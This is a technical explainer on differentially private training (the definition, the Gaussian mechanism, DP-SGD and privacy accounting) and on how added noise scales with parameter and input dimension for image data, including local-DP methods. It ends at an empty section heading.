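# Why differentially private learning loses accuracy on high-dimensional data, and on images above all

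## Differential privacy and how a network is trained under it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record used in it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics about databases, and it has since become the standard formal protection for the training data of neural networks. Typically, a user might be a hospital that wants to share a classifier trained on its patients' scans with other hospitals, without sharing the scans. Because the classifier's weights depend on the scans, anyone who receives the weights, or who can only submit scans and read the predictions, may still be able to infer information about individual patients. Differentially private training guards against this by adding random noise while the network learns, which reduces its accuracy.

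The simplest thing a trained network can leak is membership, meaning whether a given person's scan was in the training set. Classifiers tend to be slightly more confident about images they were trained on, so an attacker who has a copy of a scan can submit it and check the confidence. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets and measured how well this attack works on each patient. Averaged over all patients, it did little better than guessing, but for a few it was almost always right, and larger networks exposed more patients in this way. On a set of dermatology images, no patient was that exposed under a small network, while about one in ten was under the largest, although the largest had also been pretrained on 14 million ordinary photographs, so size was not the only difference. Whole images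 can leak too. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes an attack that uses the trained weights of a two-layer network and the initial values of its last layer to recover training pictures that look identical to the originals. That network was trained on only 100 small photographs and had four last-layer weights for every pixel value in them, a ratio much harder to reach with 200,000 scans.

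Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to reveal that a person's data was in a training set. Knolle and colleagues note that if a model predicts how cancer patients will respond to a treatment, membership in its training set reveals that the person has cancer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that a training set usually covers only part of a population, so a person can plausibly deny any inference about them. This argument seems weaker for scans than for rows of a table, because an attacker who has the exact image is unlikely to have confused it with someone else's.

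### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M, such as the training of a classifier, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The set S can stand for any outcome an attacker might look for, such as "the released classifier is more than 90% confident about this scan". The probabilities come from the randomness in training, and the inequality has to hold for all datasets, however unusual the record.

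Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means that anything an attacker sees in the classifier is at most 2.7 times as likely with the scan in the training set as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the scan was in the training set can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981 and the attacker can become at most 99.97% sure. The table gives the same calculations for the four values of ε that *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2025) proposes as standard. Its last column shows the largest share of training examples that an attacker could identify while wrongly identifying one in 1,000 examples from outside the training set.

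| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Most members found at 1 false alarm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Taken literally, ε = 8 rules out very little for any one person. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, still calls values up to 10 reasonable, but only values up to 1 "strong". The argument for accepting larger values is that the inequality covers the worst case, including an attacker who knows every other record in the training set, and real attackers usually know less.

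The term δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record in full with probability δ, which would expose δn records on average in a dataset of n. *How to DP-fy ML* therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n. Mokhtari and colleagues use the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n, which is 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes.

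Papers define "differ in one record" differently. Neighbouring datasets may differ by adding or removing a record, by blanking one out, or by swapping one for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a given ε under the swap convention is roughly twice as strong a guarantee as the same ε under addition or removal. For the hospital, the choice of what counts as a record matters more. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients. If each image is a record with guarantee ε, the ε for a patient who supplied k images can be as large as kε. In an example from *How to DP-fy ML*, ε = 2 per record becomes 40 for a user with 20 records. Knolle and colleagues saw the effect at ε = 1, where their attack did better on some patients than the per-image guarantee would allow for a single image.

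### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

The noise that a computation needs depends on how far one record can move its answer. For a function f that turns a dataset into a list of numbers, the sensitivity is

$$\Delta=\max_{D,D'}\lVert f(D)-f(D')\rVert ,$$

the largest Euclidean distance between its values on two neighbouring datasets. A count of the patients with pneumonia has sensitivity 1. A sum of quantities with no upper limit has infinite sensitivity, since one extreme record could move the total any distance. The usual remedy is to cap what each record contributes before adding.

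The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise on every coordinate, with standard deviation σΔ. For ε below 1, the classical result is that this satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.5, σ comes to 9.7, so the noise on each coordinate is nearly ten times the most that one record can move the whole answer. The restriction to small ε is a real one. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that at large ε the noise has to stay above Δ/√(2ε), whereas the classical formula shrinks in proportion to 1/ε and so eventually prescribes too little. They derived an exact condition that holds for any ε,

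$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}-\varepsilon\sigma\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma}-\varepsilon\sigma\right)\le\delta ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A computer can solve it for σ in an instant.

A private training algorithm can be built from noisy answers like these because the definition has two general properties. The first is closure under post-processing, which means that any further computation on a private output leaves ε and δ unchanged, provided it does not use the data again. The hospital can therefore publish the weights of a privately trained classifier, compress them or use them to answer queries without weakening the privacy guarantee.

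Composition describes how privacy losses accumulate when the same data is used repeatedly. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who regularly sees how many employees are in treatment for cancer. Each count looks harmless, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, it suggests that this employee is in treatment. Under the basic rule, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. When δ = 0 and the computations are independent, this follows because the probability of a series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and their exponents add.

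### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer picks a batch of examples, works out how the error on them changes with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the private version, DP-SGD, its standard form. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients, where it can bound the effect of each record. Adding noise once, to the finished weights, would be simpler, but there is in general no useful bound on how far one record can move the weights of a trained deep network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

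For a network with d trainable weights θ and a training set of N images, one step goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each image enters independently with probability q, so the expected batch size is B = qN.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each image in the batch separately. Each gradient has d coordinates, one per weight. (Ordinary training needs only their average.)
3. Clip. A gradient longer than the threshold C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while shorter ones stay as they are: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
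4. Sum the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one image now moves the sum by at most C, which is therefore its sensitivity.
5. Add a noise vector z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), that is, an independent normal number with standard deviation σC on each of the d coordinates.
6. Divide by the batch size and update the weights, with learning rate η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i}\bar g_i+z\Big).$$

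A low clipping threshold C can turn the average gradient away from its true direction, because long gradients lose most of their weight in the average, while a high C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. The choice of C does not change ε, because the sensitivity and the noise both scale with C.

The division in step 6 is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as the divisor is a constant. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that widely used code instead divides by the number of images actually drawn, or by qN, where N is the size of the private dataset. One extra record can then very slightly change the scale of the noise on every coordinate, and the more coordinates there are, the better an attacker can estimate that scale. When they audited four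 published methods on datasets of four and five images, a single step leaked more than the claimed guarantee allows. For datasets of realistic size they offer theoretical bounds rather than successful attacks, and these still leave a noticeable gap for some of the methods at 60,000 images. The accounting that follows assumes a divisor fixed in advance, independently of the data, which avoids the problem.

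### From σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps to ε

The noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T determine ε once the hospital has chosen δ.

A larger σ hides each image's contribution better. A smaller q helps because a step can reveal nothing about an image that it left out. Steinke proves that a computation with a given ε₀ on its random batch has only

$$\varepsilon_1=\ln\!\big(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\big)$$

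with respect to the full dataset. With ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01 that is 0.017.

Adding up the per-step bounds overestimates the privacy loss of a long training run, because the sum assumes the worst output at every step and the worst outputs are rare. For ten thousand steps at 0.017 each, the sum is 170, which would be no protection. The privacy loss at a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its output under the two neighbouring datasets, and it measures the evidence the step gives an attacker. It is random, because at some steps the noise makes the wrong dataset look more likely. Over T steps these fluctuations partly cancel, and their total grows with √T rather than with T.

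Software called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss over training. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which adds up moments of the privacy loss step by step and converts the total into ε only at the end. They prove that, within a certain range of ε, a σ of order q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, so for a fixed δ, ε grows roughly as q√T/σ. Their worked case has q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, or 100 passes through the data. The best general composition theorem of the time gave ε = 9.34 for this run, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. Quadrupling the number of steps raised ε to 2.55, about double, as expected from the √T scaling. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, a single step on the entire dataset at σ = 4 has an ε of about 0.9, only a little less than 10,000 steps on 1% samples.

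Privacy accountants have since become tighter and are now practically exact. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that a newer accountant can give a smaller ε for the same training run, so anyone comparing papers needs to check which accountant each one used.

### Why the number of weights does not enter

The parameter dimension d appears nowhere in this calculation, although the noise vector has d coordinates. To see why, take one step and let v and v′ be the sums of clipped gradients with and without a certain image. Their difference u = v − v′ has length at most C. If the image was in the batch, the attacker sees v + z, and the privacy loss works out as

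$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2+2\,u\cdot z}{2\sigma^2C^2}.$$

The privacy loss depends on the noise only through u · z, which measures the noise along the line joining the two sums. In every perpendicular direction, the noise has the same distribution whether or not the image was there, so the attacker learns nothing from it. When u has its full length C, the privacy loss is a normal variable with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ², regardless of the number of weights d. Sampling and composition act on that one variable, so the total privacy loss does not depend on d either.

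Zhang and Xie (2026) state in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* that a larger d does not increase the privacy loss if σ, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ are held fixed. The hospital could replace a network of 26,000 weights with one of 1.5 million, keep every other setting and report the same ε, but it would be adding noise to 1.5 million coordinates instead of 26,000.

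## How the noise grows, and with which dimension

At the same ε, the noise vector for the network with 1.5 million weights is about 7.6 times as long as the one for the network with 26,000. The factor is the square root of the ratio between the two weight counts.

### The length of the noise in one step

Each coordinate of the noise vector z has standard deviation σC, which the division by the batch size B reduces to σC/B. The expected square of one coordinate is therefore σ²C²/B². The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates, and here there are d of them:

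$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{z}{B}\right\rVert^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z_j^2}{B^2}\right]=\frac{d\,\sigma^2C^2}{B^2}.$$

The length of the noise vector stays very close to σC√d/B at every step, because so many independent coordinates contribute to it. With a million weights, the standard deviation of the length is 0.07% of its average.

The squared length of the noise grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with 100 times as many weights gets noise 10 times as long. Some papers overstate this growth. For example, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) write in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that the length itself grows in proportion to the number of weights.

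Measurements agree with the formula. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) recorded the length of the noise while training WRN-16-4, a Wide ResNet image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. The layer sizes given in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) add up to about 2.75 million weights for this model. With C = 1, σ = 0.88 and a batch of 256 images, the formula predicts a length of 5.7, and the recorded value is 5.71. With σ = 2.49 and a batch of 4,096, both the predicted and recorded lengths are 1.01. The larger batch needed a larger σ to reach the same ε, because each image is used more often, but dividing by the larger B still made the noise smaller overall.

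### Limits on a whole record and limits on each coordinate

Claims about noise and dimension can look contradictory when they rest on different assumptions about how far one record can move the answer.

DP-SGD limits the length of the whole vector that each record contributes, so the noise on each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation σC whatever d is. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the fact that Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. The length of the noise vector still grows as √d, because all d coordinates receive equal noise.

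Each pixel value usually has its own bounds, such as 0 and 1. Changing one record can then shift all d coordinates by the full range, a Euclidean distance of √d. The sensitivity therefore grows as √d, and so does the noise on each coordinate. The length of the whole noise vector grows as √d · √d = d.

The Laplace mechanism, an older alternative to Gaussian noise, depends even more on dimension. It measures sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and adds noise to each coordinate with standard deviation √2 times that sum, divided by ε. In return, it achieves δ = 0. If a vector of length 1 is spread evenly over d coordinates, their absolute values add up to √d, so the noise in each coordinate grows as √d even when the vector's length is limited. *Private Estimation with Public Data* (2022) recommends Gaussian noise for answers with many coordinates. At ε = 1 and δ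 = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise is smaller only for answers with up to about six coordinates.

| Most that one record can change | Gaussian noise per coordinate | Gaussian noise, total length | Laplace noise per coordinate | Laplace noise, total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector, by length 1 | constant | √d | √d | d |
| Each coordinate, by 1 | √d | d | d | d√d |

Relative to the longest possible answer, Gaussian noise grows as √d in both rows. The noise itself grows faster in the bottom row, but the answer can also be longer there. An average of records can have length √d when each coordinate is limited, compared with at most 1 when the whole vector is limited.

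The growth as d also assumes that all coordinates have equally wide limits. Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2023) proved in *Geometry of Sensitivity* that if the limits differ, the shortest Gaussian noise has a length proportional to their sum. Suppose half the pixels of a scan can take any value from 0 to 1, while the other half are dark borders that vary by at most a tenth as much. Noise fitted to these limits is 55% as long as the noise needed if every pixel could range from 0 to 1, whereas equal noise on every pixel would be 71% as long. The hospital would have to enforce the narrower limits by capping the border pixels, and choose those limits without looking at the private scans.

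### Releasing an average image

Suppose the hospital publishes one picture, the pixel-by-pixel average of 50,000 colour images with values in [0, 1]. Swapping one image for another changes each of the d averages by at most 1/50,000, so the sensitivity is √d/50,000. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) uses the same expression, √d/n for n records, in its tests of private averaging. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε just under 1, the classical formula gives σ = 4.84, and the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation

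$$4.84\times\frac{\sqrt d}{50{,}000}.$$

| | 32×32 images | 224×224 images |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Sensitivity of the average | 0.0011 | 0.0078 |
| Gaussian noise per value | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Total length of the Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 14.6 |
| Laplace noise per value | 0.09 | 4.3 |

The larger images have 49 times as many values, so the Gaussian noise is 7 times as large in each value and the whole noise vector is 49 times as long. The average image is still recognizable. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the noise is one level for the smaller images and about ten for the larger ones, which would look like film grain. Balle and Wang's exact condition would reduce it by a further 23%. Laplace noise would make the average of the larger images unrecognizable, because its standard deviation is over four times the range from black to white.

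The average stays usable because its noise is divided by the number of images, here 50,000. With 500 images, the Gaussian noise would be 100 times larger, at 0.5 per value for the small images and 3.8 for the large ones. It would be far larger still for a single image released on its own.

Changing the shape of the noise would not remove the growth. A record can move the answer in any direction, and the designer doesn't know which, so the noise has to be large enough in all of them. *Less is More* (2023) criticizes the Gaussian mechanism because its squared error grows in proportion to the dimension, and proposes a replacement that is supposed to have far less error. In *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms*, Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) found a mistake in the replacement's privacy proof and calculated that the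 replacement is much less private than Gaussian noise. They also proved that as the dimension goes to infinity, no added noise with the same expected squared length as Gaussian noise can achieve a smaller δ at the same ε. This result holds even for values of δ far above any in practical use, but it doesn't specify how large the dimension must be. For answers with few coordinates, they found other noise distributions with up to 15% less error than Gaussian noise.

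*General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation* (2023) shows that more complex procedures can hardly do better than adding noise if their output must equal the true average in expectation. Larger improvements would have to come from methods that accept some bias or that exploit the low effective dimension of some problems, where only a few directions matter.

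### One training step

A training step also releases a noisy average, this time of clipped gradients. Take a network with 9 million weights, about the size of WRN-40-4, for which Zagoruyko and Komodakis count 8.9 million. De and colleagues trained the smaller WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096, and reached ε = 8 after 2,468 steps. The same settings would give the larger network the same guarantee. The noise in one step would then have length

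$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt d}{B}=\frac{3\times 1\times 3{,}000}{4{,}096}\approx 2.2 .$$

The averaged gradient has length at most 1, and reaches it only if every clipped gradient in the batch has length 1 and they all point the same way. For the actual WRN-40-4, De and colleagues chose a batch of 16,384 and σ = 9.4, which reduces the noise to a length of about 1.7, still longer than the averaged gradient can be. Shanmugam and colleagues list a signal of length 1.76 for one of their runs with C = 1, but an average of clipped gradients cannot be that long, so their signal-to-noise ratios are unsafe to use here.

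A step like this can still make progress, because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σC/B, or 0.0007. The perpendicular noise does harm when the loss curves upwards in those directions. A smaller learning rate limits the harm but also slows progress along the gradient.

A standard bound from optimisation theory puts numbers on this trade-off. Suppose the loss curves by at most L in every direction, clipping has not distorted the gradient, and the averaged gradient has length g. After one step with learning rate η, the loss changes on average by at most

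$$-\eta g^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(g^2+\frac{d\sigma^2C^2}{B^2}\right).$$

The first term is the benefit of moving along the gradient, and the second is the cost of curvature, which includes the full squared length of the noise. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed improvement is a fraction

$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+d\sigma^2C^2/B^2}$$

of what it would be without noise. For the network with 9 million weights, this is 17% if g = 1 and only 2% if g = 0.3. The bound is pessimistic for a network whose loss curves strongly in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest.

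Length can also overstate how much the noise disturbs a layer's output. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the noise is a matrix of a million independent numbers. Measured in units of the noise on one weight, its length is 1,000, but its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input vector, is only about √1,000 + √1,000 ≈ 63. A gradient matrix of the same length could stretch some input by the full 1,000, because it can concentrate its whole length in one direction. Doubling both the inputs and the outputs doubles the length of the noise but raises its spectral norm by only 41%. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) uses this estimate of the spectral norm, which comes from random matrix theory, to work out how learning rates should change with layer width.

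### Thousands of steps

Over many steps, noise partly cancels while a steady gradient accumulates. The sum of T independent noise vectors is only √T times as long as one of them, whereas the sum of T identical gradients is T times as long as one. Over 2,468 steps at a constant learning rate, noise of length 2.2 per step adds up to a length of about 109, and a steady gradient of length 0.1 adds up to 247. The two totals would be equal if the gradient had length 0.044 per step, a fiftieth of the noise.

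This comparison makes longer training look better than it is, because it holds σ fixed while ε grows. Keeping ε fixed requires the noise variance at each step to rise in proportion to T, as *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) assumes in its analysis of DP-SGD. The noise's standard deviation per step then grows as √T, and the accumulated noise grows as √T · √T = T, at the same rate as the accumulated gradient.

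Combining this with the scaling that Abadi and colleagues proved, in which σ is of order q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, gives a useful estimate. Since q = B/N for a training set of N images, both the batch size and the number of steps cancel. For a steady gradient of length g,

$$\frac{\text{accumulated noise}}{\text{accumulated gradient}}\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\frac{C}{g}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{N\varepsilon}.$$

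By this estimate, a network with four times as many weights needs twice as many training images, or twice the ε, to keep the same ratio. Noise in the average image follows the same pattern, and for n images the noise per pixel is proportional to √d/(nε). The estimate ignores random differences between batches, and it fails when σ is small, because ε then rises faster than the scaling implies.

Real gradients also change direction as the weights move, so a network needs enough steps to follow them. De and colleagues trained WRN-16-4 with a batch size of 4,096 and varied the number of steps, adjusting σ each time to keep ε at 8. Accuracy peaked at about 2,500 steps, with σ near 3, and was lower with fewer or more steps. In ordinary training, more steps almost always improve the fit to the training data.

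### Input, feature and parameter dimension

The d in the formula for DP-SGD is the parameter dimension, the number of trainable weights. "High-dimensional data" normally refers to the input dimension, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image and 150,528 for a 224×224 one. A third quantity, the feature dimension, is the number of values that reach the final layer of a classifier. How closely the three are related depends on the model.

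In a linear classifier on raw pixels, the number of parameters grows with the input dimension, because each class has one weight per pixel value plus a constant. With ten classes, that makes 30,730 parameters for the small images and about 1.5 million for the large ones. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the input dimension, so under the same training settings it is 7 times as long for the large images. A fully connected network behaves in much the same way, because every unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel value.

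In a convolutional network, the number of weights need not grow with the size of the image. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The first layer of a Wide ResNet has 16 filters that each cover 3×3 pixels in three colours, so it has 432 weights whatever the image size. Later layers work the same way, and a larger image only adds positions where the filters are applied.

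The final layer could still make the number of weights depend on image size. Wide ResNets avoid this by using global average pooling before a single fully connected layer, as *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) describes. Pooling replaces each channel (the map of one filter's responses across the image) with its average. In WRN-40-4 this leaves 256 features whatever the image size, so the final layer for ten classes has 2,570 weights. If the final layer instead received every position of every channel, it would have about 164,000 weights for 32×32 images and 8 million for 224×224 images, which would nearly double the size of the network.

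The parameter dimension can also be much smaller than the network if only a small classifier on top is trained. In one experiment, De and colleagues took WRN-28-10, a network of 36.5 million weights already trained on public images, and trained only its final layer on private ones. This classifier, called a linear probe, receives 640 features, so for ten classes DP-SGD adds noise to 6,410 weights. The other weights still process every image, but they receive no noise because they don't change.

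The table gives the noise length for one step of each design, with ten classes, σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096.

| Model | Trained weights, 32×32 | Trained weights, 224×224 | Noise length, 32×32 | Noise length, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 30,730 | 1.5 million | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 3.1 million | 151 million | 1.3 | 9.0 |
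| WRN-40-4 without pooling | 9.1 million | 16.9 million | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| WRN-40-4 with global pooling | 8.9 million | 8.9 million | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Linear probe on 640 features | 6,410 | 6,410 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Noise length alone doesn't determine accuracy. De and colleagues also trained all the weights of the pre-trained WRN-28-10 at ε = 1, with the same batch size, σ and number of steps as for the probe, which trains only the final layer. By the formula, the noise was about 7.8 long when they trained all the weights and 0.10 long for the CIFAR-10 probe. Training all the weights still gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 94.8% against 93.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the probe was more accurate, at 70.3% against 67.4%.

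Confusing the kinds of dimension can lead to a wrong explanation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification*, analysed a simple classifier trained on records to which they had added noise directly. They scaled the noise to the largest sum of absolute feature values in any record, which normally grows with the number of features. As the number of features goes to infinity, their upper bound on the error rises to 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. They used this result to explain why ResNet-50, a large image classifier, did worse under DP-SGD than the smaller ResNet-18. But DP-SGD adds noise to gradients of fixed maximum length, and the two networks differ mainly in their number of weights, so the theorem doesn't describe the experiment. The experiment is also doubtful, because both private networks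 reached 98% accuracy on their training images at ε = 5, whereas De and colleagues' best private network reached about 82% with a weaker guarantee of ε = 8 and a much more careful setup.

In practice, people often use larger networks for larger images because the tasks are harder, but the noise in a step need not be longer. For the 224×224 photographs of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, De and colleagues used a network with roughly 25 million weights, σ = 2.5 and a batch of 16,384. The noise length is about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, although each ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. They could use the larger batch because ImageNet has over a million training images.

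Noise therefore grows with input dimension when it is added to the pixel values themselves, as in the average image, and each value has its own limit. It also does so in DP-SGD when the number of trainable weights rises with the number of pixels, as in a linear classifier on raw pixels or a fully connected network. Enlarging the images adds no noise for a convolutional network with global pooling or a linear probe on a fixed number of features.

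## Noisy pixels, noisy outputs and synthetic images

Both the average image and DP-SGD require a trusted party to hold the raw images and add the noise. Under local differential privacy, each person's device randomises their image and sends only the randomised copy to the collector. The definition is the usual one with a single image in place of the dataset, so the inequality must hold for every possible pair of images.

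### The cost of randomising each image

Two 32×32 colour images with values between 0 and 1 can differ by 1 in all 3,072 values, which is a Euclidean distance of √3,072 ≈ 55.4. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 × 55.4 ≈ 268 on each value, which leaves nothing recognizable in a single image. For a 224×224 image, the standard deviation is about 1,880.

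Averaging many such images reduces the noise, but slowly. In the average of 50,000 images, the noise on each value is 268/√50,000 ≈ 1.2, compared with 0.005 when a trusted party adds the noise to the average. Reaching 0.005 with local noise would take 2.5 billion images, the square of 50,000.

Randomised response, the classical alternative, reports the true value with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. *LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) gives the probability of a true report as e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) for k possible values. With 256 brightness levels and ε = 1, the probability is 1.1%, and this ε covers only one value in one pixel.

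### Guarantees for part of an image

Several methods keep images usable by guaranteeing ε-differential privacy only for changes smaller than a whole image. Pixelization replaces each square block of pixels with its average brightness. Fan (2018) added Laplace noise to the averages and proved a guarantee for any two images that differ in at most m pixels. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) gives the calculation for greyscale images with values from 0 to 255. Changing m pixels changes the averages of b×b blocks by at most 255m/b² in total, so adding Laplace noise of scale 255m/(b²ε) to each average is enough for the guarantee.

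With m = 16, blocks of 16×16 pixels and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 32, which leaves the picture grainy but readable. However, this protects only 16 pixels, a tiny part of most faces. Protecting all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 greyscale image with the same block size and ε = 1 would leave four block averages, each with noise of scale 1,020.

Liu's version uses small blocks where a mask marks a person and large blocks in the background. Dividing a block's width by 8 multiplies the noise it needs by 64. Liu tested this version on 100 portrait photographs with m = 32 and ε = 0.5, using 4×4 blocks on the person and 32×32 blocks elsewhere. Software that separates people from backgrounds still found the people's outlines, with an overlap score of 0.949, compared with 0.957 on the original photographs.

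Liu takes this as evidence that the noisy image keeps its structure, but the outline probably comes from the mask. The formula gives noise of scale 1,020 on the person and 16 in the background. After Liu's program limits the values to between 0 and 255, nearly nine in ten of the blocks on the person are pure black or pure white, so the person appears as a speckled area, bounded by the mask's edge, on a smooth background. In this test, Liu derived the mask from the same reference outlines used to score the result. The mask depends on the image and Liu's method stores it without noise, but the privacy proof treats it as fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover the outline.

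A second test used photographs of 100 celebrities. Face-recognition software identified 89% of them from unprotected greyscale photographs, 43% after pixelization with 4×4 blocks on the face, and 2% with 16×16 blocks across the whole image. These runs had ε = 5 and m = 1, so the guarantee covered a single pixel. The noise had scale 3 for the small blocks and 0.2 for the large ones, which is hardly visible. The blocks must have caused most of the drop, and ε does not measure the protection they provide.

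Describing each image with fewer numbers also reduces the noise needed. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and each image can then be stored as its coordinates along the first d directions. In *Contextualize differential privacy in image database*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022) added Laplace noise to each coordinate and converted the noisy coordinates back into an image. Some of their examples use 20 coordinates for a handwritten digit instead of its 784 (28×28) pixel values.

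Zhang and colleagues set the scale of the noise to each coordinate's range divided by ε, so ε covers one coordinate, and an image with d coordinates has a bound of dε. To get ε = 1 for a whole image with 20 coordinates, they would need noise with a scale of 20 times the range of each coordinate. The guarantee also has a gap, because they compute the average image, the directions and the ranges from the private images and add no noise to them. They processed the digits in batches of 100, so one unusual image could shift these quantities noticeably.

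Their accuracy tests don't measure private training either, because they trained the classifier on the original images and used noisy ones only for testing. Accuracy rose with ε, as expected. Keeping more coordinates did not always help, and accuracy dipped when they kept roughly 80 to 120.

### Noise on the bits of a pixel

Cao and colleagues avoid the 256-level problem by applying randomised response to single bits. A colour pixel has 24 of them, eight for brightness and eight for each of two colour channels. Their method, LDP-Slicing, first removes the image's coarse content, which makes the image harder for people to recognise. It then keeps each bit with probability e^{ε_b}/(e^{ε_b} + 1), where ε_b is that bit's privacy budget, and flips it otherwise. The 24 budgets add up to the pixel's ε.

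An error in the highest brightness bit does the most damage, so this bit gets the largest share of the budget, about 16%. At ε = 20, it is correct 96% of the time, compared with 70% if the budget were shared equally. At ε = 1, it is correct only 54% of the time. On AgeDB-30, a face-recognition test with photographs of people at different ages, the unequal split raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.7%.

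Face recognition accuracy depends strongly on ε. On LFW, a standard test in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy was 52.9% at ε = 1, close to the 50% from guessing. It rose to 89.3% at ε = 5.2 and 99.75% at ε = 20, compared with 99.77% on unprotected photographs.

On CIFAR-10, LDP-Slicing reached 80.4% accuracy, apparently also at ε = 20. Cao and colleagues report that it is more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε up to 12. This comparison is misleading, because ε covers a whole image in DP-SGD but only one pixel in LDP-Slicing. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, an ε of 12 per pixel adds up to 12,288. The bound is also weaker than stated for a single pixel of the original photograph, because removing the coarse content subtracts from each pixel the average of its 2×2 block. Changing one original pixel therefore changes four processed ones, which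 raises the bound from ε to as much as 4ε.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for a whole image is loose, but argue that independent noise on every pixel still destroys the patterns that identify a person. To test this, they used a classifier to predict whether a processed photograph and an ordinary one showed the same person. On LFW it did only 4.5 percentage points better than guessing. But a stronger attack seems easy. The attacker could run the same public algorithm on the ordinary photograph and give both processed photographs to the face-recognition model, which matches such pairs almost perfectly at ε = 20.

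### Patches and random crops

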